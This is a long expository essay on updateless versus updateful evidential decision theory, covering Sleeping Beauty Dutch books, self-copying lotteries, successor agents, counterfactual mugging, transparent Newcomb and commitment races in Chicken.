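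| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 looks good to everyone in advance, since it gains 1 on average. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the last column. Each of the other three contains exactly one awakening in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of one third. A causal agent expects bet 2 to pay 2/3 × 33, or 22, and turns it down because it costs 24.

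An evidential agent in a white room reasons that black rooms are no different for the purposes of the bet, so if she accepts here, she probably accepts there too. With probability 2/3 the other day's room is black and she gains 18 in total. With probability 1/3 it is grey and she loses 24. The expected gain is 12 − 8 = 4, so she accepts. She would reason the same way in a black room, and she ends up losing 2 in every case.

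When she counts what her black-room self would win or lose, she includes the cases where a black-room bet wins but mistakenly leaves out the only case where it loses. That case is the column she ruled out, because she never sees a white room in it. By the prior, accepting bet 2 whenever it is offered loses 3 on average, so an updateless agent who expects to respond to both colours alike turns it down.

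How closely must her choices in the two rooms be linked? Let d be the amount by which accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black one. Accepting is then worth

2/3 × (9 + 9d) − 1/3 × 24 = 6d − 2

which is positive when d is above one third. This happens to be the threshold for paying in the dollar dilemma, and it leaves plenty of room for doubt about whether the colour matters.

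Beauty could escape the Dutch book by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about what she does in black rooms. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know something special about that side. He allows that a brain scan might show that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain in the two rooms, and that she could then treat the choices as unrelated. But a scan might equally show that the colour makes no difference to how she decides, and one such case is enough for the Dutch book to succeed.

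The bookmaker also doesn't need to know more than Beauty does. He could sleep and wake alongside her, with the same drug erasing his memory, and still know when to offer each bet. She would accept the bets even if she knew his whole plan in advance.

The minimal reference class, which gave an evidential agent the right odds on the calculator, doesn't help here, because every rule gives the same three probabilities of one third. Oesterheld has suggested that an agent should identify with everything whose behaviour is perfectly correlated with its own. Beauty would then treat a black room as if she might be in it, so no column would be ruled out. She would value bet 2 at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 and refuse it. Conitzer anticipates a similar move, which puts white and black awakenings in one reference class and leaves out grey ones. He objects that only the details of the bets would justify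 that grouping, and he finds it hard to accept that Beauty's beliefs about the world should depend on which bets she might receive.

Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes only if there is a white room, and the other only if there is a black one. The numbers are the same, and the women lose 2 between them. He is more cautious about calling this irrational, since the prisoner's dilemma shows that rational agents can do badly as a group. But unlike the prisoners, the two women want exactly the same thing.

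### Proofs instead of rooms

In a reply to Christiano, Finnveden first thought that an evidential agent might still be able to update on logical arguments, even if it shouldn't update on observations. He then found a case that suggests otherwise.

Take two mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, each with an independent 50% chance of being true. Let X be the statement that both are true. Half of an agent's many copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. A copy succeeds if its statement is true, and no copy has time to try both. The agent proves Y1, so its probability for X rises from 25% to 50%.

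Now someone offers it a bet on X. If X is true, the copies who worked on Y2 have succeeded as well, and they will bet if the agent does. If X is false, Y2 is false, so only the copies who proved Y1 will bet. Twice as many copies bet when X is true, so the agent is willing to risk $2 to win $1. To check this from the prior, suppose there is one copy for each statement. Both win $1 if both statements are true, and one of them loses $2 if exactly one is true:

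1/4 × 2 × $1 − 1/2 × $2 = −$0.50

The fair odds were even, as the agent's updated belief would have suggested if it hadn't also counted the other copies.

Finnveden simplified this example in April 2026 and turned it into a Dutch book in May. Before the agent tries to prove its statement, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs the agent $1 if X is true and pays $1.10 if the agent's statement is true but X is false. If the proof succeeds, he offers a second bet that pays $0.70 if X is true and costs $1.20 otherwise. The second bet looks good to the agent because it counts the $0.70 twice and calculates an expected gain of 0.5 × 2 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.10. But an agent that takes both bets can't profit. It loses $0.30 if X is true, loses $0.10 if its statement is true but X is false, and breaks even if its statement is false.

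One reader noted that this is almost the same as Conitzer's case with two women, with proving Y1 corresponding to waking in a white room and proving Y2 to waking in a black one. In this reader's view, it makes no difference whether the agent learns from a proof or an observation. Two independent facts about cosmology and an experiment that settles one of them would give the same result. The result depends on whom the agent takes its choice to be correlated with. If the agent takes its choice to be correlated only with the copies who proved Y1, it bets at even odds and does nothing wrong.

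Finnveden thinks the argument against updating on logic is somewhat weaker than the one against updating on observations. In the calculator bet, the agent needs to be correlated only with copies who saw exactly what it saw, but in the logical case it must also be correlated with copies who proved a different statement. He also thinks such situations are rarer than ones where people have unreliable evidence about a logical fact. And he knows of no logical counterpart to another of his examples, which he considers more damaging.

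### Buying a ticket and making copies

That example targets SIA combined with EDT. An agent has $10 and cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It can donate the $10 now or buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it likes.

The ticket is a poor buy, worth $1 on average. But the agent considers a policy that Finnveden calls "buy and copy": buy the ticket, and if it wins, create 1,000 copies with the same observations as the agent has now. If the agent follows this policy, there are 1,001 observers in its present state when the ticket wins and one when it loses. Under SIA, the probability of winning, given the policy and the agent's observations, is

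(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 ≈ 0.91

"Buy and copy" is therefore worth about $91 to the charity, compared with $10 for donating now. Finnveden considers this a "pretty decisive" argument against the combination, though he grants that some adjustment might make it work.

The mistake here differs somewhat from the one in the calculator bet, where counting copies made sense because each copy's winnings added to the total. The lottery copies give the charity nothing. They only make winning look more likely to an agent that might be one of them, and an evidential agent treats this as a reason to choose the policy.

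SSA with the maximal reference class has much the same problem if the world has many other observers, since 1,000 new copies would raise the fraction of observers in the agent's state by a factor of nearly 1,001. With the minimal reference class, the probability of winning stays at 1%, and the agent donates its $10. An updateless agent also donates, because it works from the prior.

### Giving up the first update

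Christiano concludes that EDT leaves no real choice about updating. The only reasonable version, in his view, judges each possible decision by the prior probabilities, conditional on an agent with one's nature and observations making that decision. (He treats the transparent version of Newcomb's problem as a separate question about what the agent values.)

He knows this sounds wild, since updating on evidence is one of the most basic rules of reasoning. But he thinks the usual arguments for updating are about betting. Some show that a person who bets at odds other than the updated ones will lose money, and others rely on how many of the people who make an observation will turn out to be right. If a belief is the odds at which one would bet, then beliefs are outputs of an evidential agent's calculation and shouldn't also be inputs. An agent with a calculator still bets at 99 to 1 when it works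 from its prior, so from the outside it appears to have updated.

Finnveden at first described the minimal reference class as a nearly harmless form of updating. In a large and varied universe, observers of every kind exist whatever the facts are, so it rules out no worlds and the agent acts as an updateless one would. In a small universe it can rule out worlds, and the agent may then act differently from an updateless one, as it does in the termite letter case if the predictor runs no simulations. Finnveden saw little point in keeping a rule whose main effect was to create such differences, and Conitzer's Dutch book gave him a stronger reason to drop it.

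DiGiovanni defends updating. He doesn't dispute the arithmetic but denies that the agent counts anything twice. He says that a world's likelihood is a separate question from how many agents in it will choose as you do, and he sees no principled objection to considering both. He also thinks it would be strange for an agent's beliefs to depend on its theory of choice or on how much it cares about others. Christiano's argument implies that an agent torn between EDT and CDT would have to decide how far to update by how much it trusts each theory. It also implies that a selfish agent could update without running into the problem, while an altruist with the same evidence could not.

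He adds that Christiano is willing to use principles such as simplicity to choose a prior, and asks why they shouldn't also count in choosing how to update. One of his own arguments starts from the idea that "I" refers to a first-person point of view, which could equally have belonged to any observer in the world. That leads to SIA or to SSA with the maximal reference class, depending on whether the agent thinks it was more likely to exist in a world with more observers.

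This is a good defence of believing X with 99% confidence, but it doesn't make the $1,000 bet a good policy for copies who care about their joint winnings. DiGiovanni himself notes that the rule an updateless agent uses to form beliefs has no effect on what it does. The agent can be 99% confident in X after seeing the calculator's answer and still use its original 50% confidence to decide whether to bet.

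## Would an updating agent choose to become updateless?

An updateful agent can often foresee that it will make choices it would now prefer to avoid. Before any termite letter arrives, the woman who would pay on receiving one can make the same calculation as an updateless agent and find that a policy of refusing would save her $990 on average. If she could change her dispositions then, she would make herself refuse. This doesn't necessarily mean that an agent following updateful EDT would turn itself into an updateless one at the first opportunity.

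Finnveden argues that it wouldn't. The agent would change itself, but it would not become an ordinary updateless evidential agent.

### Choosing a successor

In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy a successor to play a version of the dilemma for them. Each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. A successor can be either an agent that always defects or an updateless evidential agent. The updateless agent uses its parent's prior to calculate how much money the parent can expect if the agent cooperates and if it defects, then chooses the action with the higher expected amount.

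Under both parents' priors, two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless successor. She thinks her own choice of successor gives her no evidence about which kind Bob deploys or what any successor will do. Neither side observes or predicts the other.

An updateless successor acting for Alice would cooperate, because it would value cooperating at 0.5 × $10 − $1, or $4, and defecting at about $0. If it defected, an updateless counterpart would almost certainly defect as well, and the other kind of counterpart always defects.

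Alice has a different comparison to make. If Bob deploys an updateless successor, it will go through the same calculation and pay, whichever successor she has deployed. She therefore expects $5 from Bob's side either way:

| Alice deploys | Her side receives | Her side pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The updateless successor | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| The successor that always defects | $5 | $0 | $5 |

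Alice deploys the defector. She already knows what an updateless successor would do, so its cooperation would not be news to her, though it would be good news to the successor, whose decision is still open.

If Bob reasons as Alice does, he deploys a defector too, and both get nothing when they could have had $9 each. But if Alice thinks Bob probably reasons as she does, her choice of successor is evidence about his, and the table's assumption no longer holds. Suppose the chance that Bob deploys an updateless successor is 65% if she does and 35% if she doesn't. Deploying one is then worth $5.50 and deploying the defector is worth $3.50, so she deploys the updateless successor. With these stakes, she does so whenever her influence at the time of the choice is above one tenth.

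Finnveden uses "son-of-EDT" to mean the agent that an EDT agent would choose to become. He suspects, but doesn't prove, that son-of-EDT generally behaves as in the example, helping the agents that the original agent was correlated with at the time of the choice, without particular regard for its own correlations.

Such a successor is updateless about some things, but it starts from whatever its parent knew when she built it. If Alice builds it before she has seen anyone else choose, it can keep using the d of 0.64 from the model with the unknown t, however many cooperators it sees later. If she has already seen two cooperators and her influence is down to 0.08, she builds a successor that defects in the $1-for-$3 dilemma and never returns to 0.64. Similarly, a woman who can rewrite herself only after opening the termite letter will make sure that she pays.

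The result also depends on neither side observing or predicting the other. If each successor could see which kind it was facing, an updateless one would pay another updateless one and refuse to pay a defector. Deploying an updateless successor would then be worth 0.5 × $9, or $4.50, while a defector would receive nothing. Alice would therefore have an ordinary causal reason to deploy the updateless successor.

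### An agent that is already updateless

The opposite question is whether an updateless agent would want to become something else. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch a proof that it would not. The agent uses its prior to compare whole policies, some of which include self-modification. For each policy that does, another produces the same outward behaviour without any modification. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then behave as the rewired robot would have. The proof assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Under this assumption, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

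Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, since an agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation never has to decide whether to trust its later self. An agent that evaluates one response at a time does have to decide this, and it needs stronger assumptions. In their example, such an agent gets $10 if it presses a green button on two occasions and $5 if it presses a red one on both, with its memory wiped in between. If it knows this is its second turn and expects that it pressed red on the first, it presses red again. It would have reason to become an agent that compares whole policies.

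An updateless agent can be content to stay updateless even though an updateful agent wouldn't choose to become updateless. The fairness assumption explains much of the difference. If it held for Alice, building something that pays Bob would be as good as paying him herself. In Finnveden's example, her successor's decision to pay is evidence about Bob's side, but her decision to build that successor isn't, even though Bob gets the same dollar either way.

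### Influence in one direction

Which agents son-of-EDT tries to benefit depends on its parent's correlations. Evidential influence between two agents can run in only one direction, because each agent's d depends on what that agent already knows.

This happens in the circle of three described earlier, where Alice chooses after getting a report of what Carol did, and Bob chooses after getting a report of what Alice did. Alice's act gives her good evidence about what Bob will do, but Bob's act gives him hardly any evidence about what Alice did.

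If Alice does the opposite of what Carol did, Bob receives a different report from the one Alice received, which may make his choice weaker evidence about hers. Finnveden thinks Alice should probably still pay, because the argument for paying is the same after either report.

He then turns to a case with no reports, where he stipulates one-sided influence to find out whom it gives an agent reason to help. Alice, Bob and Carol each have two buttons. Pressing one costs $1 and sends $3 to one of the other two. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has the same over Carol, and Carol has the same over Alice, with no influence in the other direction.

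It might seem that Alice should send money to Bob, the person her choice tells her about. But she has to ask what Bob would be doing if he did the same:

| Alice sends $3 to | The matching act for Bob | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, whom she can influence | He sends $3 to Carol, whom he can influence | −$1.00 |
| Carol, who can influence her | He sends $3 to Alice, who can influence him | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |

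Alice gets nothing when Bob pays Carol. She wants Bob to help those who can influence him, because she is one of them, so she helps the person who can influence her. The others reason the same way, so each person in the circle pays the next.

For this to work, the agents must form a closed circle or an endless line, with each able to influence the next. If Carol had no influence over Alice, Carol would have no reason to pay Bob. Bob's paying Alice would then not be evidence that Carol would pay him, so he wouldn't pay either, and Alice would have nothing to gain by going first.

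In the circle with reports, influence is lopsided because the agents have seen different things, not because one of them has made a mistake. If evidential influence is only a feature of each agent's probabilities, there is no obvious reason to expect two agents' figures to match.

### Which facts are worth paying for

An agent that is unsure who can influence whom may be able to find out. Finnveden gives each of the three agents three extra buttons, a, b and c, which they can press for $0.10 each. Button a reveals whether Alice's influence over Bob is total or zero, which are equally likely. Button b does the same for Bob's influence over Carol, and button c for Carol's over Alice. The three answers are independent, and each agent commits in advance to a policy about which buttons to press and when to send money.

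Alice could ignore the new buttons and always send Carol $3, which is still worth $0.50. Or she could press a and send the money only if she can influence Bob, since influencing him is her only reason to pay. This halves her expected payment. But if her policy is evidence about Bob's, he too will send money only if he finds that he can influence the next person, Carol. Alice then gains only when she and Bob both get a positive answer, which happens a quarter of the time.

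Her remaining option is to press c and send the money only if Carol can influence *her*. The matching policy for Bob is to check whether Alice can influence him. Whenever Alice does have influence over Bob, he finds that she does, and pays. She loses none of the cases in which her policy was going to bring her money:

| Alice's policy | Cost of button | Expected payment | Expected receipts | Value |
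|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send to Carol | none | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send if Alice can influence Bob | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send if Carol can influence Alice | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Paying to learn about her own influence leaves Alice worse off than not investigating at all. Making her payment depend on both answers isn't much better, at $0.30. Finnveden calls the general conclusion "quite wild": an agent should investigate who can influence it, but should care about whom it can influence only when that bears on something else it needs to know.

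He compares Alice's influence over Bob to a desire to buy what Bob has to sell. Sellers benefit from finding out who most wants their goods, because the goods then go to the right people. Alice, as a seller, learns from button c whether Carol is a customer. She would learn from button a how much she wants what Bob is selling, but it's enough for Bob to know that.

The conclusion is less strange when influence is mutual, because finding out whether you can influence someone is then the same as finding out whether they can influence you. In the $1-for-$3 dilemma, suppose Alice and Bob can both check a single fact. Each has an influence of 0.5 over the other if the fact is true and 0.1 if it is false. With even odds, paying without checking is worth −$0.10. Checking and paying only if the fact is true is worth 0.5 × (1.5 − 1), or $0.25, minus the cost of checking, so both should check if it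 costs less than $0.25.

Alice and Bob can even start with different opinions. If Alice gives the fact only a 10% chance of being true, checking is worth $0.05 to her and $0.25 to Bob. If checking costs $0.02, both have reason to check. If it costs $0.10, only Bob does, and his reason is in doubt because he can no longer assume that Alice will do what he does.

This again leaves out observing and predicting. In Newcomb's problem, an agent has good reason to find out whether the predictor is accurate. Alice also must not treat her own decision as given when she works out Carol's influence over her, since that would reduce the influence to zero.

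An updateful agent that can't commit to a policy has a further difficulty. If Alice presses a button today but leaves the sending until tomorrow, tomorrow's Alice will help whoever can influence tomorrow's Alice. Today's Alice has no use for a fact that would lead her later self to help people who have no influence over today's Alice, or for a fact that her later self would ignore. So she will generally give something up to learn about Carol only if the information bears on Carol's influence over both today's Alice and tomorrow's.

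### Refusing to look

Sometimes an updateful evidential agent will go further and refuse information that costs nothing. This conflicts with a well-known result that I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains the proof, a version of which he found in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every possible answer e. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each answer, and

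Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U | a, e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · E[U | a, e]

so looking can't make the agent's prospects worse, provided that the answers have the same probabilities on both sides.

For an evidential agent they may not. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* works out what EDT needs for the proof to go through. Each answer must be as likely if the agent looks as it is if the agent acts without looking, whatever the act. And once the act and the answer are given, having looked must make no further difference to how things turn out. (Looking up the villain of a crime novel violates the second requirement, because it spoils the book.)

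Newcomb's problem violates the first if the agent may look inside the opaque box and the predictor has allowed for this. As Skyrms points out, an evidential agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees. Looking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty. With Schwarz's 95% predictor, the agent expects $950,000 if it leaves the opaque box closed and takes only that box, but $51,000 if it looks. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, the experimenters reveal the contents unless the agent pays $1 to stay ignorant, and the agent pays. On Schwarz's figures, it would pay up to $899,000.

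An updateless agent wouldn't pay to avoid looking, because its policy is to take one box whatever it sees. The updateful agent would also rather keep its money and bind its later self to taking one box, if it could. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that paying protects the updateful agent from a later choice it already regrets, so they don't rest their main case against EDT on the payment.

Causal agents sometimes refuse free information too. In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if it predicted that the agent would look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if it predicted that the agent wouldn't. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which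 is worth only $0.50 on average by its current probabilities. A causal agent therefore chooses not to look.

It is also not obvious that a rational agent must always look when looking is free. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine a glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in sixty directions. If the hand is at 53, the glance narrows its position only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the glance makes "even" seem more likely, although the true number is odd. The glance would be equally misleading if the hand were at an even number, so someone about to bet on odd or even does better not to look. Ahmed and Salow think a sounder rule is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. Looking is usually a way to do this, but an updateful evidential agent that looks into the opaque box takes both boxes whatever it finds there.

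Setting predictors aside, Finnveden thinks that learning something is harmless for an updateful evidential agent if it doesn't change the agent's correlations or reveal too much about the agent's bargaining position. A change in correlations can lead a later self to help people the present self had no reason to help, or to stop helping people the present self did have reason to help.

Bargaining position matters because some deals are worth making only before the parties know who will benefit. Suppose that either Alice or Bob, with equal probability, will come into money, and that the lucky one could spend $1 to give the other $3. If Alice's influence over Bob is 0.6, resolving now to share is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × $3 − 0.5 × $1, or $0.40. If she first learns that she is the lucky one, Bob has nothing to offer her and she keeps her dollar. Bob is likely to make the same choice she does about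 whether to find out first, so she has a reason to commit to sharing before either of them knows.

### Paying for bad news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but wrong to rely on Newcomb's problem, because other theories also recommend taking one box there, for reasons unrelated to managing the news. They offer a case in which no later decision is at stake.

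Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will torture John if it lands tails and release him if it lands heads. He first waits through two rounds. In each round, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it flashes red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

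If John isn't someone who pays, the light hasn't been rigged and he is 90% likely to face torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself. In that case the first light could have been green, which would bring the chance of torture down to 50%. He doesn't know which round it is, so paying puts the chance somewhere between 50% and 90%. That is better news than 90%, so EDT recommends paying the dollar, even though the payment does nothing to prevent the torture and only gives him evidence that he paid before.

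An agent that updates by the minimal reference class would avoid this problem. It rules out only the worlds in which John never sees red, so the chance of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein prevent this by adding a second coin that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, and John therefore never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, the chance of torture is about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, every major view about self-locating belief gives these numbers. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the light is rigged by John's actual choice and not by any inclination he might notice beforehand.

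This also undercuts the claim that evidential agents end up rich. The kidnappers torture payers just as often as non-payers, but payers see more red lights for each instance of torture. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He thinks such comparisons show little, though, since almost any theory does better than almost any other in some case.

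Payers are tortured no less often than refusers, which suggests a reply on behalf of EDT. Under the prior, John has a 50% chance of torture whether he would pay or refuse on seeing red. The policy of paying costs him $1.09 on average and gets him nothing, so an updateless evidential agent keeps its money. The rigged light has news value only for an agent that conditions on it before choosing. The case is therefore a serious objection to updateful EDT, the theory Isaacs and Levinstein set out to criticise, but not to the updateless version.

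An updateful John could take advantage of this only if he acted before the first light, when he would gladly make himself into someone who refuses. Once he has seen red, becoming that person looks like bad news, so he would turn down the chance even if it were free.

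## What does it cost to disregard what one has learned?

The most obvious objection to an updateless agent is that it sometimes knowingly loses money for nothing in return, because doing so is part of the policy that looked best given the agent's prior.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example is the coin toss from Oesterheld's argument about the postal worker. Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, gives $10,000 to agents it predicts would have paid on tails. The case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that if there are many quantum worlds, the coin lands tails in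 nearly all of them, so hardly anyone anywhere receives the $10,000.

An updateful evidential agent refuses to pay, while an updateless one pays. Paying is the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as being a payer raises the probability of a reward on heads by more than one percentage point.

The case for paying has three premises:

1. By the prior, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth $0.
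2. The $4,950 already allows for the loss on tails.
3. If a policy was best by a calculation that allowed for what happened, then what happened is no reason to abandon it.

So does the case against:

1. The agent knows that the coin landed tails.
2. On tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing.
3. An agent should choose by how things are, as far as it knows, and ignore how they might have been.

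Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises on either list. The two sides disagree about the third premise on each list, and it is difficult to argue for either premise without assuming it. Defenders of paying say that payers do better on average. Opponents answer that this average includes the world where the coin landed heads, and whether that world should count is the point in dispute.

Some defenders reply that we do decision theory in advance, to guide choices we haven't faced yet. They argue that anyone thinking about the case now doesn't know how their own coin will land, so both outcomes should count. I think most opponents could accept this and still refuse to pay, because it shows only that, before the toss, one should want to be someone who pays. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* traces much of the dispute between academic philosophers and LessWrong writers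 to the two camps answering different questions in this way.

Intuitions vary with how the story is told. According to LessWrong's entry on the case, Yudkowsky thinks most people would pay if Omega often made such offers. But in that version even a causal agent might pay, to improve its chances next time.

A reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Several readers thought you should pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you still have to live next to Bob and would like him to do such favours again. Bob might also have given you the winnings without asking whether you'd have covered a loss. So the case may show only that people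 like to repay favours.

Another version is meant to avoid the disputed average. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other side. Someone who would pay either way is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who would refuse either way is certain to get nothing. This is a good argument against an agent that ignores what its act indicates about its other possible acts. It doesn't count against an updateful evidential agent, which has seen heads and treats paying now as evidence that it would have paid on tails. If paying raises that probability by more than one percentage point, the agent pays too. In Nesov's original case, such evidence couldn't help, because Omega gives nothing to anyone on tails.

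### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the updateful agent is the one who ends up poorer. The agent can see into both boxes before choosing. LessWrong's page on the problem notes that the predictor can't simply fill the second box for everyone who will end up taking one box. Some agents would take both on seeing a full box and only one on seeing an empty box, so whatever the predictor did would be wrong. A rule that works is to fill the box exactly when the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent then has four policies:

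| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the predictor does | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Leaves it empty | $0 |

An updateful evidential agent that saw a full box would take both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and taking one box can't be good news about a million it can already see. The predictor foresees this, so the agent finds an empty box and leaves with $1,000. An updateless agent takes the full box and leaves $1,000 behind. (If the predictor occasionally makes mistakes, its best policy is the second one, since it may as well take the $1,000 when the box is empty.)

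In this version, the argument that one-boxers end up rich favours the updateless agent over the updateful one. The sacrifice is also easier to accept than in counterfactual mugging, because the agent who gives up the visible $1,000 still gets the million, whereas an agent who pays Omega on tails ends up $100 poorer.

An updateful agent could get the million too if it understood the problem and could bind itself before it saw the boxes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes a deposit of $1,001 that the agent gets back only if it takes one box. Taking both would then leave it with $999,999, a dollar less than taking one. Once it has seen the million, it no longer has a reason to make the deposit.

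### Whether the other copy matters

Christiano suggests that some of this dispute is about what an agent values, or whom it identifies with. In one example, someone is split into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. Pressing A's button takes $1 from A and gives $2 to B, while pressing B's does nothing.

Suppose that neither copy knows which one it is, and that each cares only about its own money. The copies will do the same thing, so pressing is worth

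0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50

and every kind of evidential agent presses. Now suppose that each copy sees its letter. For the copy that sees "A", pressing costs $1, and the only possible reason to do it is that B gets $2. An updateless A still presses. A selfish updateful A doesn't.

On Christiano's reading, the updateless A acts as if it cares about every copy, including those who have seen something different, while the selfish A cares only about copies who have seen what it has seen. If so, neither has made a mistake in reasoning. He also thinks this gives a rather boring explanation of why an agent might want to make itself updateless. Any two people could gain by agreeing to care about each other's welfare, and A and B are in an unusually good position to do so because they start out identical, which also makes the fair terms obvious.

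If both copies simply want people to be happy, there is no conflict left, and A presses after seeing its letter.

This works well for A and B because both exist. Suppose that Omega's money goes to a charity, and that the agent cares only about how much the charity receives. After tails, paying takes $100 from the real charity and gives nothing to anyone real. However unselfish the agent is, it has no reason to pay unless it also gives weight to what would have happened on heads. Christiano suspects that the word "exist" is the source of the confusion. He asks in what sense a copy doesn't exist if its decision affects what another copy gets. He is less confident about this than about his argument against updating. His question seems fair to me when Omega simulates the agent, but much weaker when Omega predicts the agent in some other way.

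Finnveden separates two things that an agent might care about:

- a recent copy of itself that has had one different experience
- a version of itself that, on the ordinary view, doesn't exist

Finnveden thinks it is clearly reasonable to care about both a living twin and an imaginary one, and that a selfish agent might sensibly care about neither. He suggests that caring about only one may depend on a confusion about existence or personal identity. But caring about the living twin and not the imaginary one is an ordinary and intelligible preference, and I don't see that he has shown otherwise.

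### Chicken and the race to commit

Losing $100 to Omega is minor compared with the problems that Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes, which arise when several agents try to predict one another. Soto was responding to the claim that superintelligent AI systems won't have trouble bargaining because they will be updateless.

His main example is Chicken. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 0, and the one who swerves gets −1. Each gets −10 if they crash. If both swerve, each gets between −1 and 0.

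Suppose that Bob throws his steering wheel out of the window, and Alice sees him do it. An updateful Alice swerves, because swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. If Bob knows this about her, he has a strong incentive to throw it out. *The Commitment Races problem* concludes more generally that among agents who adapt to their incentives, the first to commit can gain a great deal. Such agents may still resist a threat to deter later ones, as when a child who expects more bullying refuses to hand over their lunch money, but they give in when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

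An updateless Alice can use her prior to choose her response to Bob's commitment, as if she were moving before him. But Bob may be updateless too. Suppose each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will yield to a committed driver. Committing then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for each of them, while yielding loses 1, so they both commit and crash.

More thought might have saved Alice and Bob, but Soto points out that thinking about the other driver is already a way of learning about them. Alice may worry that if she thinks for another minute, she'll realise that Bob is stubborn and end up yielding. That gives her a reason to commit before she has thought much. Soto quotes Demski's description of the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

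Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness doesn't require ignorance, because an updateless agent can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent doesn't have to avoid information, but it still has to decide in advance which information may affect its actions, and it can get this wrong. For example, if Alice lets her driving depend on Bob's, he can exploit her, and if she doesn't, she may crash into someone who was never going to swerve. No rule settles the choice for every prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that together lead to bad outcomes.

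### Refusing to yield now and then

One of Soto's readers proposed a policy between always yielding and never yielding. Alice first offers Bob a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If she finds that he has committed to going straight, she goes straight too, just often enough that committing is worse for him on average than accepting her offer.

With the payoffs above, it doesn't take much. The coin toss costs Bob 0.5 on average. If he commits instead, and Alice refuses to yield with probability r, he loses 10r. He therefore does worse by committing whenever r is above 5%. Here is how Alice fares against a driver who works out her policy before deciding whether to commit, and against one who goes straight whatever her policy is:

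| Alice's policy towards a committed driver | Driver who considers her policy | Driver who always goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse slightly more than 5% of the time | −0.5 | −1.45 |
| Never yield | 0 | −10 |

Alice does better by occasionally refusing to yield than by always yielding if fewer than about 53% of the drivers she might meet always go straight. Never yielding beats always yielding only if fewer than 10% of them do. Occasional refusal is therefore much safer than never yielding, but an updateful Alice can't adopt it, because whenever she meets a driver who always goes straight, she prefers yielding (−1) to crashing (−10).

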